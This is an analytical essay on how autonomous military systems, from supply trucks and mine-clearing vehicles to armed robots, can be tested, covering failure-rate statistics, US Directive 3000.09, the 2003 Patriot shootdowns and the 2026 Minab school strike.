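The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the Pentagon, examined these problems in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018). Sparrow, Tate and colleagues conclude that statistical sampling will not work for advanced autonomous systems. (David Sparrow, the lead author, is not Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who objected to armed robots.) An autonomous machine's behaviour depends on its sensor readings, its memory, its mission and the actions open to it. These combine in far too many ways to test, and nobody knows how often each combination will occur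 in use, even when no enemy is involved.

Not knowing the operational profile, meaning the conditions a system will meet in use and how often, is a harder problem than the number of combinations. Testers can estimate a failure rate from a sample of the combinations, but they cannot choose a representative sample without knowing the profile. The same applies to Lin and colleagues' doubt about complex software.

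Testers who don't know how often each kind of situation will come up in use can partly get around this by setting a limit on the failure rate for each kind. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of these rates, so it cannot be higher than the worst of them, whatever the weights are. Suppose the truck has to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, and testers list ten kinds of terrain. If they knew how often the truck would meet each kind, 3,000 encounters without a failure, in the right proportions, would be enough. Otherwise, they need 3,000 without a failure on each kind, or 30,000 in total.

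That extra testing is especially worthwhile in war, because an enemy who discovers that the truck handles smoke badly will use smoke as often as possible, which could make the worst case common. The method still does not protect against situations missing from the list.

Sparrow and colleagues recommend examining how a machine makes decisions as well as counting its failures. They divide the process into perceiving the surroundings, reasoning about them and selecting an action. In 2018, before investigators had explained Uber's fatal crash, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible causes, each of which would call for a different repair. The car might have mistaken the pedestrian for a harmless object, misjudged where she was, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have recognised the danger and left the response to the driver.

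Such records are especially useful when failures are few, because one or two failures are too few to give a good estimate of the failure rate. They can also show when a test succeeded for the wrong reason, for example if a vehicle stopped because it detected the sled under a dummy and would not have stopped for a person. In the Navy's June accident, a full record of commands should have shown whether a person or a program started the engine.

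Testers would then combine this evidence with simulation and design analysis in an *assurance argument*. Sparrow and colleagues point to explosives, which the military puts into service once analysis shows that the chance of catastrophic failure is below a threshold, typically one in a million or one in 10 million. Such a low rate is impractical to demonstrate directly by testing. But engineers understand how a detonator fails much better than how a neural network misreads a scene. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for recording and judging a machine's decisions still need development, so for now the approach works best for simple parts such as the X-62A's safety filter.

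### Fixed routes and minefields

Tests are most useful when they closely match the real job. If the supply truck only drives a fenced five-mile road between two depots, testers can run it on that road. The 20,000 miles are then 4,000 trips, and if none has a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is about 1 in 1,300 trips. That is still a weak limit, but the trips represent the real job, and the fence will still keep people away once the truck is in service.

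An empty desert also keeps people away, but crossing one was difficult at first. In DARPA's first long-distance race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, a converted Humvee stopped after 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, several teams completed a 132-mile course, according to C4ISRNET, a military technology publication that calls the desert the easy challenge. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told the publication in 2018 that armies lacked the large, clean data sets behind most successes in machine learning, and that there was no reliable way to retrain machines for changing environments.

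Mine clearance suits staged testing better. The MV-4 is a five-ton, remotely operated vehicle that beats the ground with a flail and hammer to destroy mines or set them off. Everyone already stays away while it works, so a loss of control is unlikely to hurt anybody. The most dangerous failure is missing a mine that somebody later steps on, and testers can measure how often the vehicle misses mines by burying dummies. If it misses none of 3,000 dummies, testers can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1 in 1,000. It would then leave at most 0.2 mines behind, on average, in a field of 200.

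Unlike pedestrians, mines don't move or react to the vehicle. Dummy mines still have to match real ones, and the test soil has to match the real ground, since a flail that works in dry sand may leave mines behind in frozen clay or among tree roots. But testers can dig up the soil and check, which is much easier than predicting how people in an unfamiliar city will behave.

### Skipping stages in wartime

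During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army shortened its tests to get robots to soldiers sooner. Cast reports that testers normally tried equipment in hot, cold and tropical conditions, but skipped the cold and tropical tests for some urgent programmes. Johnson thought they still knew fairly well how the equipment would behave in those two countries, though not elsewhere. That seems optimistic for Afghanistan, which has very cold winters. For many systems, testers reported capabilities and limitations instead of giving a pass-or-fail verdict, and some went to the war zones to observe the equipment in use. Soldiers in the war zones were already using versions of the MV-4 before it reached the production stage of the normal process.

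Whether to skip a stage depends on whether the delay would cause more harm than the test would prevent. Suppose clearing mines by hand badly injures ten soldiers a year, and a robot would reduce that to two a year, both because of faults in the robot. A further test would take six months and find half of those faults. The delay would cause four extra injuries, and fixing the faults would prevent one a year, so the test would reduce total injuries only if the robot stayed in use for more than four years. If the robot might instead cause 20 injuries a year, fielding it untested could injure more soldiers than clearing mines by hand. The decision therefore requires a rough upper limit on the number of injuries the robot could cause, which has to come from the earlier stages.

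Ukraine has gone further by using the war itself as a test. In July 2025 its state-backed defence technology group, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send new weapons for Ukrainian forces to test at the front and report back on. Combat provides the real operational profile, including an enemy who adapts, so it avoids the problem that Sparrow and colleagues describe. But it also exposes soldiers, and sometimes civilians, to failures that testing on a range would have revealed more safely.

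Combat records can be poor, too. If 100 drone boats set out and 60 return, the enemy may have sunk the other 40, or some may have failed on their own. Unless the lost boats sent back data first, the fleet's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 40%, even if the 60 survivors worked perfectly. Troops are also likely to notice a missed target sooner than harm to a bystander nobody saw.

Ukraine's best-known successes at sea are weak evidence about autonomy. Reuters reports that its sea drones, which cost close to $250,000 each and have largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mostly remote-controlled. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command. Ukraine's record can show that a hull, an engine and a radio link survive combat, but human operators made the decisions that software would have to make on the American boats.

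## Can staged testing show that an armed robot chooses targets as well as a soldier?

Unlike a driverless supply truck, which should avoid hurting anyone, an armed robot has to attack some people and spare others. It may fire on someone whom the laws of war protect, such as a civilian or a surrendering soldier, or it may fail to fire at a real threat. Lin and colleagues want its mistakes to be no worse on average than a typical soldier's, but a single average doesn't show how many mistakes of each kind it makes.

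### Wrongful attacks and missed threats

Suppose a robot's software gives each person a threat score, and the robot fires if the score is above a threshold. Fighters usually score higher than civilians, but the scores overlap because some civilians carry tools that look like rifles and some fighters hide their weapons. In the table, both groups' scores follow bell curves, and the fighters' average is three standard deviations above the civilians'. The last column is for a better robot, for which the difference is four standard deviations.

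| Civilians wrongly fired on | Fighters missed | Fighters missed by the better robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 18% |

Raising the threshold for firing reduces wrongful attacks but increases missed threats, and only a robot that distinguishes people better can reduce both. A robot that never fires would pass a test that counts only wrongful attacks. Testers also have to measure both errors at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could use a cautious setting for the trials with civilians and an aggressive one for the trials with fighters.

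If a robot correctly refuses to fire on 300 stand-in civilians, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on its rate of wrongful attacks. At that rate, it would make 100 wrongful attacks in 10,000 encounters with civilians, and an army in a city could have that many encounters within days. Even that bound holds only if the 300 trials are varied.

The share of civilians among the people a robot encounters also affects how many of its targets are civilians. On a range with 300 stand-ins for civilians and 300 for fighters, a robot on the table's middle setting would fire on about 3 civilians and 225 fighters. In a town where only 100 of every 10,000 people are fighters, a robot with the same error rates would fire on 99 civilians and 75 fighters.

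### The proposed tests

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine could show intelligence by conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. A "military Turing test" would apply this idea to decisions to fire. Soldiers and a robot would face the same staged situations, and judges would try to pick out the robot's decisions. Taken literally, this is the wrong test, because a robot that copied soldiers' mistakes would pass, while one that made far fewer could fail because judges could easily identify it.

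A better test would have the judges grade the decisions. Testing soldiers on the same course would also provide a human benchmark, which armies' casualty records do not. This benchmark might be stricter than soldiers' performance in war, because soldiers who know that nobody can shoot back have less reason to fire too soon. The test would still have to be large. Suppose the robot and the soldiers each face 200 situations involving civilians, and on average the robot wrongly fires in 4% of them and the soldiers in 2%. The robot would still have about a 15% chance of making no more of these mistakes than the soldiers.

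*Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind* (Hill and Thompson, 2016) proposed a test in which a team of robots would have to free hostages faster and with fewer mistakes than the best human teams. Hill and Thompson both taught at the US Army War College and wanted the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons. They chose hostage rescue because the rooms are cramped and confusing, and because decisions to kill come too quickly for a person to approve each one.

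They do not say how many rescues the test would need. Suppose the best human teams kill a hostage in 1% of staged rescues and the robots do so in 0.5%. Testers would need about 3,700 rescues by human teams and as many by robots to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. A test range could stage that many, at some expense, and a building with a few rooms is much easier to reproduce than a city. But nearly everyone inside is either a hostage or a hostage-taker, so success would be weak evidence of how well the robot would choose targets on a street with shopkeepers, police officers and armed guards.

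Hill and Thompson propose four more tests. In one, robots receive orders that do not fit the situation and have to decide whether to follow them. To pass, a robot would need a freedom that Lin and colleagues wanted to withhold, since they would not allow a robot to choose its own goals.

The US Army has run a more modest test with Wingman, a robotic Humvee with a machine gun. According to C4ISRNET, the Army tested it on Scout Gunnery Table VI, the course for certifying combat vehicle crews. The targets, some of them moving, range from infantry cut-outs to silhouettes of armoured vehicles. Wingman can drive itself between set points and track targets with its cameras, but a person in a second vehicle has to press the trigger. That vehicle carries five people, two of whom drive the robot and operate its gun.

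The course tests whether the people and the robot together can move, communicate and hit targets, but not whether the robot can choose targets. To test that, the Army would have to add unarmed figures and let the software decide whether to fire, perhaps with a laser in place of the gun. Even then, the course wouldn't test whether the robot recognizes surrender, because a plywood soldier can't drop a rifle and raise its hands.

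### Kill boxes

Lin and colleagues would confine the first combat robots to areas that civilians have presumably fled. People often call such an area a *kill box*, but in US military doctrine the term means a block of ground and the airspace above it where aircraft may attack without coordinating each strike with commanders on the ground. Aircrews still have to identify their targets, so calling an area a kill box is not evidence that civilians have left it.

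The presumption that a district's residents have left can be nearly true and still be dangerous. Suppose 99% of 20,000 residents have left and 300 fighters have moved in. The district now holds 500 people, 200 of them residents. If the robot treats everyone as hostile, 40% of the people it attacks will be civilians, probably those who were too old or ill to leave.

Troops could search a random sample of homes beforehand. If they find nobody in 300 of the district's 5,000 homes, as many as 50 homes (1%) could still be occupied. Aerial cameras can cover more ground but miss people in cellars. The evidence goes out of date as people return for food or relatives, so a commander would need to keep checking and stop the robot when the checks fail.

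A robot's clean record inside a kill box cannot justify using it elsewhere. If no civilians are present, a robot that cannot distinguish them from fighters will still attack none, however long it operates. Testing in a kill box can show whether the robot moves reliably and stays inside the boundary, but its treatment of civilians has to be tested another way.

### What the rules require

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the main American rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Tests must be realistic and provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

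Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, points out that an earlier version of the directive used "ensure" instead of "provide sufficient confidence", and considers the new wording softer (Scharre 2023). The new wording is also more accurate about what testing can show, because a finite number of trials cannot ensure anything. But the directive does not say how much confidence is sufficient.

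The directive also sets no permitted error rate. Designers are supposed to reduce the chance of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, which does not mean the weapon must never attack. The Pentagon's research chief has to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A substantial change to the software, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case, though the U.S. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of waivers.

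Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen, don't need this senior review. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular group of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks that may have belonged to the group, it is unclear whether a person is still choosing the targets. Tan reads the directive as not currently authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports that American forces have deployed any, though the Pentagon has not said so directly.

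The 2023 directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put the review process into law and require weapons to record how they selected targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the missing error data. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon has requested two-thirds less money for that office.

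Written requirements also work only if people follow them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the congressional watchdog, in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review too. Article 36 does not set an error rate either, or specify how states should test a weapon.

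The lawyers can largely leave the choice of target to the soldier when the weapon is a rifle. Part of that choice is built into an autonomous robot, so whether its use is lawful depends on how well it distinguishes lawful targets from other people in a particular setting. The lawyers therefore need test results, and someone has to decide what results are good enough. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not set a threshold score for doubt.

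### Enemies who learn

An error rate measured on a test range is an average over the situations that testers staged. In war, the enemy helps to choose the situations. Suppose the robot wrongly fires on 10% of civilians who carry long pipes, and 1 civilian in 1,000 carries one. These errors add 1 wrongful attack per 10,000 encounters with civilians. If an enemy pays people to carry pipes past the robot until 1 civilian in 20 does, the figure rises to 1 in 200.

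An enemy might want an armed robot to attack the wrong people. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily introduced weapons into killing friendly troops or local civilians. A host country might then expel American forces. An enemy can also dress its fighters in whatever clothes make the robot hold fire.

Testers can hire opponents to look for such tricks, and the directive's requirement for adaptive adversaries seems to call for this. It would probably find more faults than random trials, as the search for harmful sensor errors did in Warner and colleagues' work on a commercial truck. But if the hired opponents find nothing in a month, testers can't calculate a failure rate from that, because a real enemy may have years to look and better ideas.

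The directive also requires software that engineers can reprogram quickly, so an army could respond to a new trick within days. But each repair makes some of the earlier test results out of date. An enemy who keeps inventing tricks can force the army to choose between software with a known weakness and software with little testing.

### Who counts as a civilian

On a range, testers know which dummies represent civilians because they decided it beforehand. In war, whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on facts that may not be visible. Under the Protocol, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man on a roof with a telephone may be directing mortar fire or calling his wife, and a woman with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding her animals.

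A test with dummies measures how often the robot agrees with the people who wrote the test. If experienced officers disagree about 5% of the staged cases, a robot that differs from the official answers in 3% might be making serious mistakes, or it might differ only in cases where the officers also disagree. Leaving out the disputed cases would make the score easier to interpret, but it would also remove the cases where soldiers' judgement matters most.

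Recordings of past operations could help where investigators later established who the people in them were. Such cases are scarce and probably come mostly from attacks that someone complained about. A recording also cannot show what would have happened if the robot had waited, shouted a warning or moved to get a better view, as an unsure soldier can.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify and attack incoming missiles largely automatically. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

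A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many kinds in use around the world. Broad criteria act as a low threshold, which reduces missed missiles but increases attacks on aircraft. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery had no direct communications of its own with headquarters because the equipment was still in transit. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms.

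The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had done well against missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board blamed the shootings partly on poor identification equipment and on an operating style in which crews trusted the automatic system too much. It also noted that the identification problems had appeared in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. The exercises had revealed the fault without casualties, but no checkpoint kept the Patriot out of combat until the fault was fixed.

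The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what the errors are counted against. Two of the 11 targets in these figures, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the system shot down one in 20,500. The rate per observation would be lower still, because the board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A system that shot down one aircraft in 20,500 would have an 86% chance of completing 3,000 representative test flights without a mistake. A few staged flights with a failed transponder and a missile-like descent might have exposed the danger much sooner.

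### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, shows how an attack can go wrong before any weapon reaches its target. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

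The role of AI is in dispute. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline names only AI, but the list does not identify AI as the only or main cause.

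Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, but had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence.

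These accounts are partly compatible. Maven may have recommended the site because its data were old, and a person may then have approved it without checking the data. It remains unknown how much the recommendation influenced that person, and whether analysts working without Maven would have noticed the school. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators began interviewing service members after an inquiry opened in March. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

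Testing the robot alone would miss errors in the target list, a problem Minab illustrates even though it was not a case of an autonomous robot choosing the wrong target. Suppose 1 entry in 100 on a target list is out of date, and a robot attacks the wrong building in 1 of every 1,000 missions where the entry is correct. The total error rate is about 1.10%, and making the robot ten times as accurate reduces it only to 1.01%. Human approval helps little if the person approving relies on the same outdated photograph.

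An exercise could test the whole chain of analysts, software and commanders. Testers could plant outdated entries in a practice target list, such as a school still listed as a barracks, and count how many the chain catches. The exercise should run at wartime speed, because staff with an hour for each target may catch errors they would miss if they had only a minute.

### Replies and narrower roles

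Soldiers also face deceptive enemies, uncertain identities and bad intelligence, so these difficulties do not by themselves show that robots would do worse. Lin and colleagues ask only for a machine that does better than people. A fair test of that compares a unit with robots to one without, using the same intelligence against the same enemy. But the comparison has to include what soldiers do after a mission begins. An infantryman who reaches a supposed barracks and hears children can call off the attack. A robot might do the same, but only if its designers gave it that ability and someone tested it.

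A stronger reply from defenders is that robots feel no fear. A soldier who hesitates may die, but an army can set a robot's threshold for attacking high and accept the loss of some machines. In the table, cutting wrongful attacks from 1% to 0.1% doubles the missed threats, which may be tolerable if only robots are at risk but is much less so when a robot is guarding people. Lin and colleagues add that robots could act as "unblinking observers" and report abuses by the soldiers around them. Their recordings could also help investigators build the missing human benchmark.

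Armies could also collect a lot of evidence by running the software without a weapon. If a robot's cameras and computer ride on an unarmed vehicle through a peaceful city, practically every decision to fire is a mistake, and nobody gets hurt. Thirty thousand varied encounters without a decision to fire would give a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such mistakes in that city. The test would not measure missed threats, and the bound might not hold in war, which changes how civilians look and behave. Still, a robot that failed this test would clearly be unfit for a street with fighters in it.

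Testing provides the strongest evidence in narrow roles, such as defending a ship against missiles. The targets are fast objects with nobody inside, the robot does not have to judge anyone's intentions, and testers can fire at target drones over an empty sea. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, though these weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) describes treaty proposals with a similar division, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the others.

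The Patriot was being used for missile defence when it killed three friendly airmen, so a narrow purpose does not guarantee easy target choices. Missile defence can be narrowed further, though. A system that fired automatically only on objects faster than any crewed aircraft would not have shot down the Tornado, but it would have left slower missiles to human crews, who might miss some. Testers could disable such a system's launchers, run it beside a busy airport and count the airliners it misidentifies as missiles. Observing thirty thousand flights would take about a month. Testers would then have to add the rarer cases themselves, using uncrewed aircraft that dive towards the radar with their transponders switched off.
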